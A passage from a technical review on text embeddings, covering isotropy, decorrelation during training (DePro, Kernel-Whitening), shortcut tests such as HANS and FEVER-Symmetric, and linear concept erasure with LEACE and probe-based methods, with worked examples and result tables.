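Mickus and Attieh also tested their argument by training embeddings directly on four classification tasks, such as sorting sentences by sentiment. During training, the clusters became clearer and IsoScore fell, with correlations between the two measures of −0.81 to −0.98. This confirms that training for classification makes embeddings less isotropic, but it doesn't show that making them isotropic afterwards lowers accuracy on new texts. Mickus and Attieh acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover new texts, and that isotropy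 might even help by keeping embeddings from fitting one set of labels too closely.

Mickus and Attieh suggest that similarity and retrieval benefit from isotropy because these tasks need graded judgements. If embeddings form tight clusters, cosines differ abruptly between pairs of texts in the same cluster and pairs in different clusters, so they are a poor measure of the degrees of relevance in between. This fits the overall pattern of whitening results, though Mickus and Attieh say they don't yet have a full theoretical explanation.

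Some newer encoders produce different embeddings for different tasks, depending on an instruction added to the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used this to compare tasks within one model. They embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for each task and calculated IsoScore:

| Instruction for | gte-Qwen2 | E5-mistral | nomic |
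|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.156 |
| Clustering | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| Retrieval, queries | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.211 |
| Retrieval, documents | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.193 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.213 |

The embeddings for classification and clustering were the least isotropic in all three models. In gte-Qwen2, a few coordinates held nearly all the information needed for classification. Using only the first two of its 3,584 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on the classification tasks, while E5-large scored 75.7 with all 1,024 of its coordinates. Whitening would give those few useful directions the same variance as thousands of others, which may help explain why whitening is risky before classification.

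Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured isotropy without changing it, so their results show how isotropic these models' embeddings are for each task, but not which degree of isotropy works best. Even for retrieval, gte-Qwen2's score of about 0.08 is far below 1, the value whitening is meant to produce. More isotropic encoders also don't generally work better. The larger models in the comparison tended to have lower IsoScores and better results. E5-large, for example, had an IsoScore of about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for E5-small.

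## Can decorrelating features during training remove shortcuts?

Whitening removes only linear dependence between coordinates, and researchers usually apply it after training, when the encoder has already learned its shortcuts. Two methods from 2022, DePro and Kernel-Whitening, work during training and also target nonlinear dependence. Both raised BERT's accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on test sets built to expose shortcuts. But ordinary whitening during training did nearly as well, and there is little evidence that such gains carry over to other shortcuts.

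### Uncorrelated features can still be dependent

Two features can be uncorrelated even when one completely determines the other. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance. The covariance of x and x² is the average of x³ minus the product of the averages of x and x², which is 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0. In an embedding, x might measure how formal a text is, from slang to legal prose, and x² might measure how far the style is from ordinary writing in either direction.

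Two variables are independent only if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. Nobody can check every function, but one can check a random sample. Random Fourier features are functions of the form

h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ)

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is a random angle between 0 and 2π. With ω = 1 and φ = 0, leaving out the factor √2, the three values of x give cosines of 0.54, 1 and 0.54. The same function of x² gives the same three numbers, so the correlation is now 1 and the dependence is visible. An unlucky draw can miss it. With φ = π/2, the function of x gives 0.84, 0 and −0.84, which is uncorrelated with any function of x².

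The method therefore draws several functions for each coordinate. Five functions of coordinate A and five of coordinate B give a table of 25 covariances, the cross-covariance matrix. The penalty for this pair is the sum of the squared entries, and a value near zero suggests that the two coordinates are close to independent. In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) consider five functions per coordinate enough in practice. An embedding with 768 coordinates has 294,528 pairs, so the full penalty adds up about 7.4 million squared covariances.

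### Breaking a dependence by reweighting examples

Zhang and colleagues, who work with images, use the penalty to choose a weight for each training example. If most photographs of dogs show them in water, those of dogs on dry land should get larger weights. The method alternates between finding the example weights that minimise the penalty and training the network on the weighted loss. Nothing in the data marks which features are relevant, so the method tries to decorrelate all of them.

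Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label in 90 of 100 examples. Giving the other ten a weight of 9 balances the two groups, with a total weight of 90 each. But the result now depends heavily on ten examples. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 180² / (90 × 1² + 10 × 9²) = 36

Estimates from the weighted data are about as noisy as estimates from 36 equally weighted examples, so the effective sample size is about 36. If the feature agrees with the label in 99 of the 100 examples, the effective sample size is only 4. If it agrees in all 100, reweighting can't work because there are no examples where they disagree to give more weight to.

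(Zhang and colleagues' published formula, which DePro reuses, multiplies each feature by the example's weight before taking the covariance, so the weights enter it squared. Take two features coded +1 and −1, with both values equally common, that agree in 90 of 100 examples. The formula reaches zero when the ten exceptions have a weight of 3, and the features then still agree in 75% of the weighted data. The usual weighted covariance gives the correct weight of 9.)

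MultiNLI contains a real case close to 90:10. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in the other 261. Balancing the two groups would require weighting each of the 261 exceptions by 8.3, leaving an effective sample of about 931 out of 2,419. It could also strengthen another shortcut, which is to treat a negation found only in the premise as a sign of contradiction. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have such a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and their share of the total weight would rise from 5.5% to 25%.

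Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, reweighted training examples to weaken the correlation between phrases and labels. They used FEVER, a dataset that pairs claims with Wikipedia evidence that supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in claims labelled "refutes". Reweighting lowered this to 35%, close to the one third expected if phrase and label were unrelated. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on a test set without such clues, but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary FEVER data.

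Schuster and colleagues knew that the clues were in the wording of the claims. Decorrelating all the coordinates of an embedding doesn't require knowing where the clues are, but the weights must satisfy many more conditions. A batch of 32 examples has 32 weights, while removing even the linear correlations between 768 coordinates imposes 294,528 conditions. Weights for one batch can lower the penalty but generally can't bring it to zero, so Zhang and colleagues also keep a running summary of features and weights from earlier batches.

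The decorrelation penalty doesn't include the labels. It can weaken the link between a document's length and its label only if other coordinates already track what makes the document relevant. If the encoder represents length but not whether a document answers the query, there is no relevance feature to decorrelate from length.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why weighting training examples to make all features independent works better in theory than in practice. With unlimited data in which every combination of feature values can occur, a linear regression with these weights ignores the spurious features. With limited data, the weights make the estimates noisier, especially when causal features are strongly correlated with one another, because the method tries to break those correlations too. The paper proposes learning several sets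 of weights from different random starting points and averaging them. Averaging reduces the random error in the weights, but can't supply combinations of features that are missing from the data.

### How DePro works

*Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) adapts this approach to text with a method called DePro, which fine-tunes BERT on pairs of sentences, such as a premise and a hypothesis. BERT reads both sentences together, and the vector of its special start token serves as the embedding of the pair.

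DePro first applies random Fourier features to every coordinate of this embedding and learns example weights that reduce the cross-covariance penalty. It then trains BERT and the classifier on the weighted loss. This method therefore decorrelates the coordinates only across the weighted training examples. New texts get no weights, so the coordinates of their embeddings may be as correlated as before.

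DePro also has a purification step, which tries to keep useful information in the embedding. It measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each token's input vector, and discards the tokens with the weakest effect, such as punctuation. It then uses the contrastive loss InfoNCE to train the pair's embedding to share more information with the remaining tokens. This step doesn't distinguish causal words from spurious ones. If the model relies on "not" as a shortcut, changing the vector for "not" will affect the loss strongly, so purification will tend to keep it.

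DePro needs task labels but no labels for the spurious feature. Its settings still have to be chosen, and Dou and colleagues report the best ones separately for each test. On FEVER, for example, DePro worked best on one version of the shortcut test with twice as many random features as original coordinates, and on another version with four times as many. Someone who doesn't know what kind of text a model will be used on couldn't choose settings this way.

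### Kernels and whitening inside training

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel-Whitening*, start from the same kind of embedding but replace the random functions with similarities to reference texts. A kernel is a similarity function, here one that is close to 1 for nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If g(x) lists the kernel similarities between a text x and the reference texts, and G is the table of similarities among the reference texts, the new representation is

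φ(x) = g(x) G^(−1/2)

The Nyström approximation gives each text a new representation, φ. For two reference texts, the dot product of their new representations equals their kernel similarity, so a linear operation on φ can capture nonlinear relationships in the original embedding. The references are the current batch and a running summary of earlier batches.

Kernel-Whitening weights training examples, as DePro does, to reduce the covariances in each batch between the coordinates this mapping produces. The mapping doesn't whiten anything by itself, despite the method's name. Unlike in DePro, the classifier works on the transformed representation, so new texts have to go through the same mapping. Kernel-Whitening also needs only task labels. It made a training pass over MultiNLI 38% slower than ordinary fine-tuning.

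*WhitenedCSE* (Zhuo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added whitening to contrastive training on a million unlabeled sentences from Wikipedia. The method shuffles an embedding's coordinates, divides them into groups, applies ZCA whitening within each group and restores the original order. Different shuffles give slightly different versions of the same sentence's embedding, which serve as matching pairs.

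Whitening the coordinates in groups raised BERT's average score on seven sentence-similarity benchmarks from 76.25 to 78.78. Whitening all coordinates together lowered it to 72.11 with ZCA and 68.55 with PCA, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute partly to estimating the covariance from batches of only 64 sentences. The best setting was 384. Going by their formulas, this is the number of groups, so each group contained only two coordinates. Whitening during contrastive training may therefore need to be very partial to be effective. Zhuo and colleagues didn't test for shortcuts, so we can't tell from the higher similarity scores whether the embeddings depend less on length or wording.

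### HANS and FEVER-Symmetric

McCoy and colleagues created the HANS test set to target three faulty rules for natural language inference. The rules say that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words, any unbroken sequence of its words, or any complete phrase or clause within it. The last rule wrongly implies that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50% on the 30,000 pairs.

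BERT came close to doing this. It was nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but it never recognised non-entailment when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on sentences with "if", correctly rejecting 49% of hypotheses taken from the conditional clause.

FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a fact-checking model uses the evidence. Schuster and colleagues found that BERT could classify 61.7% of FEVER claims correctly without seeing any evidence, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To remove the clues in the claims, they wrote a contrary claim-evidence pair for each original pair. For example, the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" comes with evidence that he is English, and in the contrary pair both the claim and the evidence call him American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs creates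 two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim then appears once with each label, so the claim alone doesn't indicate which label is correct. Later papers report two versions of the test, and *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists 712 pairs in each.

The table shows accuracy in percent. All the models are versions of BERT-base.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
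|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| DePro | 83.2 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| DePro, decorrelation only | 82.6 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| DePro, purification only | 84.7 | 63.2 | 85.9 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Linear whitening during training | 83.7 | 70.4 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Kernel-Whitening | 83.9 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 70.3 |

(The last two rows use 384 coordinates and come from Gao and colleagues, who give BERT's score on the second symmetric test as 63.1.)

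Most of DePro's gain comes from decorrelation, which also seems possible without advance knowledge of the shortcut. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports that a method using a separate claim-only model gained 9.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric, about the same as DePro's 10.0 on the first version of that dataset.

The case for nonlinear decorrelation is weaker, because linear whitening during training reached 70.4% on HANS, only half a point below Kernel-Whitening. Holstege and colleagues got much worse results when they whitened MultiNLI embeddings after training, but they studied negation, not word overlap.

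Dou and colleagues also replaced the random Fourier features with a β-VAE, a network that compresses its input into a code with roughly independent coordinates. Accuracy on HANS was 67.3% with the β-VAE and 70.3% with random Fourier features. They suggest the compression discards useful information. This is plausible, but the difference may be partly due to chance.

### How reliable are the gains?

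Accuracy on HANS varies widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with several other debiasing methods, and the best method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. If DePro's runs varied as much, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. DePro's advantage over the β-VAE is hardly larger than that, and Kernel-Whitening's half-point lead over linear whitening is far smaller.

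The gains over plain BERT are large enough to exceed this noise, but the HANS baseline is uncertain. Gao and colleagues mark the results they produced themselves, and BERT's 61.1% on HANS is unmarked. Li and colleagues give 62.4% for the same model, while Ravuru and Srivastava's runs averaged 52.4%. A gain of 9 or 10 points is about as large as the gap between these baselines, so a fair comparison has to train both models in the same setup. The FEVER-Symmetric baseline varies less, since *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.1% with a standard deviation of 1.5.

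Newer work has mostly tried other methods on these tests instead of rerunning the two from 2022. Li and colleagues' DBR masks the words that most influence a prediction and trains the model to make similar predictions without them. It reached 68.6% on HANS with no loss on MultiNLI, and 59.2% and 66.4% on the two symmetric tests. These scores are lower than DePro's, but the comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Ravuru and Srivastava both leave out DePro and Kernel-Whitening.

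A better pretrained model can help more than any of these methods. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, RoBERTa averaged 74.5% on HANS with no debiasing, higher than any score in the table. The 2022 decorrelation results are for BERT, and the benefit for newer encoders may be smaller.

### Do the gains carry over to other shortcuts?

DePro's own results also show some benefit against a second shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone, though much less than against word overlap. On MNLI-hard, which contains MultiNLI examples that a classifier can't solve from the hypothesis alone, DePro raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.8%. That removes 8% of BERT's errors, compared with 24% on HANS, the word-overlap test.

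Kernel-Whitening's results on paraphrases are a clearer reason for caution. Gao and colleagues trained models on Quora question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, and tested them on PAWS, whose paired questions share most of their words but often differ in meaning. According to *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), models trained on the Quora data do worse than random guessing on PAWS, where most pairs are not duplicates.

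| Model | Duplicates | Non-duplicates | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 |
| Linear whitening, 384 coordinates | 75.3 | 41.3 | 58.3 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 384 coordinates | 72.7 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 64 coordinates | 91.2 | 32.4 | 61.8 |

With 384 coordinates, accuracy on non-duplicates more than quadrupled, but accuracy on duplicates fell by 24 points. Guessing without reading the questions would average 50 in the last column, so Kernel-Whitening made the model much less likely to answer "duplicate" and only slightly better at telling duplicates from non-duplicates. HANS and FEVER-Symmetric contain equal numbers of each answer, so a shift towards one answer wouldn't by itself explain the gains there.

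Ravuru and Srivastava tested dependence-breaking weights on two tasks by adding them to a method that already discounts examples a shortcut-only model can solve. On HANS, the combination did slightly better than the method alone. On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic", the weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 64.7% for BERT and from 64.9% to 61.8% for RoBERTa. The best method on CivilComments, Deep Feature Reweighting, was no better than ordinary training on HANS. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT also didn't carry over to CivilComments, where RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy without debiasing.

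Whether debiasing helps on a new dataset also depends on whether that dataset contains the old shortcut. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that debiasing a model trained on MultiNLI improved its results on JOCI, where MultiNLI's clues are misleading, but worsened them on SNLI, another inference dataset that crowdworkers wrote in a similar way, with similar clues. *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (2020) reports better accuracy across datasets with every debiasing method tested, but some loss of accuracy on the original SNLI test. Neither paper studied DePro or Kernel-Whitening, but the same trade-off should apply to any method that removes a shortcut.

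These results don't directly apply to search. DePro and Kernel-Whitening use BERT to encode two texts together in one embedding, so a coordinate can track the word overlap between them. A dense retriever embeds the query and the document separately, and overlap emerges only when it compares the two vectors. Decorrelating a document's coordinates might still separate its length from its topic, but Dou and Gao didn't test this.

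### Combinations that a task needs

Some tasks depend on two features together. For example, a negated hypothesis contradicts the premise only if it denies something the premise asserts. The two features here are whether the hypothesis contains a negation and whether, apart from any negation, it repeats the premise's statement. Making them independent does no harm by itself, because a classifier can still check whether both are present.

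The difficulty arises if the encoder has a coordinate for C, since DePro also tries to make C independent of A. As C never occurs without A, their covariance is

P(C) − P(A)P(C) = P(C)(1 − P(A))

This is zero only if C never occurs or A always does. The weights can make it zero only by discarding every example of the combination, or every example without A. In practice they would reduce it only partially, and real coordinates don't correspond so neatly to features, but the penalty still discourages a dependence that the task needs.

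The accuracy figures are consistent with such a loss. Decorrelation alone lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on MultiNLI and 1.8 on FEVER, and purification recovered 0.6 and 0.9 points. But giving up a shortcut would also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) uses random Fourier features and example weights in a method for making models forget selected data. It warns that the random features may scatter information needed for classification, and it adds a term to the training objective to preserve that information. One could measure the loss directly by comparing how decorrelation changes accuracy on examples that require a combination of features and on examples that one feature is enough to classify.

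## Can a known surface property be erased from an embedding?

DePro and Kernel-Whitening decorrelate every coordinate because they have no information about which ones track a shortcut. If a surface property is known and some texts are labelled with it, linear concept erasure can instead change the embeddings so that linear classifiers can no longer predict that property. This has greatly improved comparisons between documents from different sources or in different languages. But it also removes part of any causal feature correlated with the property, and it can leave traces that nonlinear methods detect.

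### Removing one direction

The simplest method removes a single direction n, a vector of length 1, from an embedding v:

v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩n

Here ⟨v, n⟩ is the dot product, which measures how far v extends along n. In the egg example, the third coordinate tracked length, so n is (0, 0, 1) and the projection sets that coordinate to zero. The query becomes (2, 1, 0), document A becomes (2, 2, 0) and document B becomes (2, −1, 0). A's cosine with the query rises from 0.44 to 0.95 and B's falls from 0.78 to 0.60, so A, which contains the answer, now ranks first.

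With a real encoder, one has to estimate n. A common choice is the difference between the average embedding of texts that have the property and the average of texts that don't, scaled to length 1. Projecting out this direction gives the two groups the same average. A linear classifier then can't predict the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as the logistic loss. This condition is called linear guardedness.

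### LEACE

Many transformations give the two groups the same average. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. (The name stands for least-squares concept erasure.) Let c be the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the property, let W = Σ^(−1/2) be the ZCA whitening matrix, and let u be Wc scaled to length 1. LEACE computes

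x′ = x − W⁻¹ u uᵀ W (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula centres and whitens the embedding, finds its component along u, converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. Whitening therefore only determines what to subtract, and the remaining embedding keeps its original scale. Multiplying out the matrices gives

x′ = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The numerator in brackets is the least-squares estimate of the property from the whole embedding, apart from a constant. LEACE subtracts a multiple of c proportional to this estimate, which makes the embedding's covariance with the property exactly zero.

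For a yes-or-no property, c points along the difference between the group averages. The simple projection and LEACE therefore move embeddings along the same line but by different amounts. Suppose the first coordinate is s + t and the second is t, where s is a text's source (+1 or −1) and t is its topic, with variance 4 and no correlation with s. The group averages differ only in the first coordinate. The simple projection sets that coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, t), with an average squared change of 5. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives s, so LEACE can remove only s and leave (t, t), with an average squared change of 1.

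Both results contain the same information, but their geometry differs, which matters for search and clustering. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that erasing a yes-or-no property removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates. Erasing a property with three categories, such as which of three sources a text came from, can remove two.

### How source and language distort similarity

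Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to collections that combine several sources or languages. In their example, a political scientist clusters senators' tweets with bill summaries. Many of the clusters contain mostly tweets or mostly bills, even though both kinds of text discuss topics such as immigration.

A likely reason is that contrastive batches often come from a single source, as Fan and colleagues note, so the encoder rarely has to give texts from different sources similar embeddings. Similarly, training a multilingual encoder on large amounts of data in one language at a time tends to separate the languages in the embedding space.

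Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a German court summary and its French counterpart have a similarity of 0.5 from their content, while two unrelated German summaries have 0.1. If sharing a language adds 0.3 and having different languages subtracts 0.3, the French counterpart scores 0.2 and the unrelated German summary scores 0.4, so the unrelated summary ranks higher. Leaving German documents out of the search works for someone who wants only French results, but it doesn't help with clustering or with searching both languages together.

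### Before and after erasure

Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models, including small English ones and the multilingual E5 family, on two kinds of data. The first came from the Comparative Agendas Project, which assigns newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders to the same 21 policy categories. They grouped the texts into 21 clusters and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster.

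The second kind was pairs of documents about the same event. Summaries of US Supreme Court cases came from Wikipedia, the legal database LexisNexis and the case archive Oyez. Summaries of Swiss court decisions were in German, French and Italian. To imitate a collection in which only some documents have counterparts, Fan and colleagues kept up to 1,024 pairs for each comparison and randomly discarded one document from each remaining pair. They fitted LEACE to the pooled embeddings using only the source or language labels, not the pairings. They then used each paired document as a query and measured how often its counterpart ranked first (recall@1).

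| Model | Bills and news: purity | LexisNexis and Wikipedia: recall@1 | German and Italian: recall@1 | French and Italian: recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.040 → 0.260 |
| GIST-large | 0.361 → 0.492 | 0.305 → 0.414 | 0.014 → 0.090 | 0.144 → 0.551 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.324 → 0.463 | 0.254 → 0.384 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.968 → 0.979 |
| E5-base | 0.240 → 0.375 | 0.188 → 0.341 | 0.124 → 0.749 | 0.821 → 0.979 |
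| E5-large | 0.224 → 0.373 | 0.209 → 0.381 | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.831 → 0.983 |

E5-large improved most on German and Italian, where recall@1 rose from 0.175 to 0.826. Erasure can't add information to an embedding, so E5-large's embeddings must already have contained enough about each case to match the summaries, but the difference between the languages had hidden it. MiniLM's recall@1 rose to only 0.023, probably because the model represents little of the meaning of German or Italian text.

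All ten models improved in every comparison except where recall was already perfect, though some gains were tiny. When Fan and colleagues clustered executive orders with news, E5-small's purity rose only from 0.289 to 0.290.

The paired data suits erasure well. Both sources cover many of the same cases, so a document's source is only weakly related to its content, and erasing the source removes little of the content. Fan and colleagues also fitted LEACE to the same texts they tested it on. This is realistic for a fixed archive, but it doesn't show how well the eraser would work on documents added later.

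The gains were larger where one direction dominated the embeddings. Across the paired datasets, the share of variance along the main eigenvector had a correlation of 0.79 with the percentage improvement in recall@1. For German and French summaries, that eigenvector separated the two languages almost perfectly. Whitening would also shrink this direction, regardless of what it encoded. When Fan and colleagues removed the main eigenvector instead of using LEACE, the gains were less consistent and scores on general benchmarks fell sharply.

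### Erasers on unfamiliar data

Fan and colleagues also checked whether an eraser fitted to one collection damages embeddings of other texts. They fitted one eraser to bills and news and another to LexisNexis and Wikipedia, and applied both to MiniLM and E5-base-v2. Average nDCG@10 did not fall on legal and news retrieval tasks, and most scores on eight sentence-similarity benchmarks stayed the same or rose negligibly.

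The erasers did no harm, which is reassuring but not very surprising. Each one removes one direction out of several hundred, and Takeshita and colleagues found that encoders lose little even when half of their coordinates are missing. The erasers also brought almost no benefit on these tasks. The largest gain Fan and colleagues mention was on a set of legal cases, where nDCG@10 rose from 0.197 to 0.218.

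Fan and colleagues suggest that erasure may help less when matching short queries to long documents, as in ordinary search, than when comparing similar documents. They cite an earlier study of multilingual retrieval in which removing language with LEACE gave mixed results. A query and a document differ in form as well as language, so an eraser fitted to documents may not work on queries.

### Removing a machine-text direction at search time

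Retrievers learn from relevance labels to prefer machine-written text, and Huang and colleagues tested the simple projection as a remedy. They paired human-written passages with a language model's rewrites, subtracted each human version's embedding from its rewrite's, and averaged the differences to get n. For each test collection, they estimated n from 1,100 pairs from the other collections. They then projected n out of the passage embeddings and left the queries unchanged. This is enough when the score is a dot product, because the query's component along n then contributes nothing to it.

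The table shows how much of the original bias (ΔNDSR@5) remained. The first column uses the average bias over five datasets, so preferences for human-written and machine-written text cancel out. The second uses the average size of the preference, regardless of direction, over all 14 datasets, calculated here from the published values.

| Retriever | Bias remaining, five datasets | Size of bias remaining, 14 datasets |
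|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 10% | 39% |
| RetroMAE | 48% | 44% |
| coCondenser | 52% | 54% |
| TAS-B | 65% | 62% |
| DRAGON | 67% | 67% |

The 10% figure for ANCE therefore makes the projection look more effective than it was. On SciFact, for example, the projection turned a slight preference for machine-written text (−0.025) into a larger one for human-written text (+0.095). Still, the preference shrank in 68 of the 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. When Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with text from a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, it shrank in 23 of 25 combinations. The remaining preference was 24% to 52% of its original size, depending on the retriever.

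Removing one direction can't erase all the effects of rewriting, because rewriting doesn't shift every passage's embedding the same way. In the fact-checking collection FEVER, the cosine between an individual passage's shift and the overall direction averaged 0.15. A shift with that cosine has only about 2% of its squared length along the overall direction. For one passage the cosine was −0.22, so rewriting had moved it slightly the opposite way. Huang and colleagues suggest removing several directions instead of one.

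The figures on retrieval quality come from an earlier version of the paper, *Data, Not Model*, in which Huang and colleagues estimated n for each test dataset from 1,000 pairs in that dataset. Average nDCG@5 over the 14 datasets changed by no more than 0.003 for any of the five retrievers. The largest single loss was for ANCE on the web queries of DL20, from 0.716 to 0.671. The projection also overcorrected badly in that case, changing ΔNDSR@5 from −0.034 to +0.270. The averages suggest that the method has little effect on retrieval quality, but a single retriever and collection can be an exception, so both bias and quality are worth checking before using it.

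### When the property is correlated with relevance

Erasure becomes costly when the property is correlated with a causal feature. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate r for relevance and another, a, for length. Each is +1 or −1 with equal frequency, and they agree in 90% of documents, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Setting the length coordinate to zero is not enough for linear erasure, because a classifier can still predict length from relevance with 90% accuracy. LEACE has to remove the predictable part of relevance too, and leaves

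r′ = r − 0.8a

The variance of r′ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so 36% of the causal feature's variance remains. With a correlation of 0.3, 91% would remain. These figures hold if the embedding represents length perfectly. If a linear estimate from the embedding explains only a fraction R² of the variance in length, the 36% falls to 1 − 0.8²/R², which is 20% at R² = 0.8.

| Document | Share of documents | r before erasure | r′ after erasure |
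|---|---|---|---|
| relevant, long | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| relevant, short | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| irrelevant, short | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |
| irrelevant, long | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |

Long and short documents now both average zero, so the erasure has worked. The sign of r′ still gives the right answer for every document, but the margin is small for 90% of them. If the encoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the relevance coordinate, erasure lowers accuracy from 98% to 69%.

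The erased embedding also fails the editing test. Padding a short relevant document lowers r′ from 1.8 to 0.2, although the document is just as relevant. Before erasure, the relevance coordinate did not depend on length. Linear erasure removes the correlation between a property and the embedding across a dataset, but changing the property in a document can still change its embedding. In a new collection where length and relevance are unrelated, r′ would have a correlation of −0.62 with length. Fan and colleagues similarly warn that LEACE may add bias to similarity scores by altering content related to the erased property.

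One remedy is to estimate the length direction from pairs of texts with the same meaning. If every document appears in a long and a short version, length is uncorrelated with relevance in the fitting data, and LEACE removes only the length coordinate. Huang and colleagues' pairs work this way if the rewrites preserve the meaning. Without pairs, another option is to require zero covariance between the embedding and length within relevant documents and within irrelevant ones separately. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* studies a constraint of this kind, which needs task labels as well as labels for the property.

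SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, erases the property while keeping the embedding's covariance with the task label unchanged. In the two-coordinate example, it can only multiply r′ by a constant, which is a weaker remedy because the margin and the noise grow by the same factor. This rescaling may still help a probe with a penalty on its weights.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, had the same difficulty with the Waterbirds images. They knew the background of every image, but the background and bird features were linearly mixed, which made the background hard to remove. They gave all four combinations of bird and background equal weight before training a linear map to separate the two. For one image encoder, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.7%, close to the 82.9% reached by a probe trained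 on images without the correlation.

### The case against probes

Before LEACE, the main erasure methods relied on classifiers that predict the property. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Joshi and colleagues applied to word overlap, repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes its direction from the embedding. Adversarial methods train an encoder so that a probe fails to predict the property. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats removing a whole set of directions as a game between a linear predictor of the property and a projection that removes those directions.

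Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe for a property often uses task features as well, even when it doesn't need them. Suppose one coordinate tracks contradiction, the task feature, and another tracks negation, the property. The texts closest to the probe's boundary are at (0.5, 1), with a negation, and (−0.5, −1), without one. A probe that uses only the negation coordinate classifies every text correctly, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from these two texts. Tilting the probe's direction towards (0.5, 1) increases that distance to about 1.12, so a max-margin probe will use the contradiction coordinate too.

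INLP then removes the tilted direction, which moves a text at (0.5, 1.5) to (−0.2, 0.1) and reverses the sign of its contradiction coordinate. A classifier that used only this coordinate was unaffected by negation before the removal, but now its prediction changes because of the negation. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't repair the damage, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the embedding.

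One test of erasure used classifiers trained on texts that all had the same value of the property, so the classifiers couldn't learn to depend on it. Removing the property should therefore not have affected their accuracy. But on MultiNLI, using 20 rounds of the removal method INLP to erase negation reduced a RoBERTa classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

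Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task with text length as the spurious property, Kumar and colleagues stopped INLP when accuracy began to fall. When length and label agreed 80% of the time, changing a text's length shifted the resulting classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

Adversarial removal reduced the dependence on negation in MultiNLI but left a substantial part of it, and it made no significant difference in the tweets. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether a property's own features are gone, because if the property agrees with the label in 90% of texts, a probe can reach 90% accuracy from legitimate task features alone.

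### Which objections apply to LEACE?

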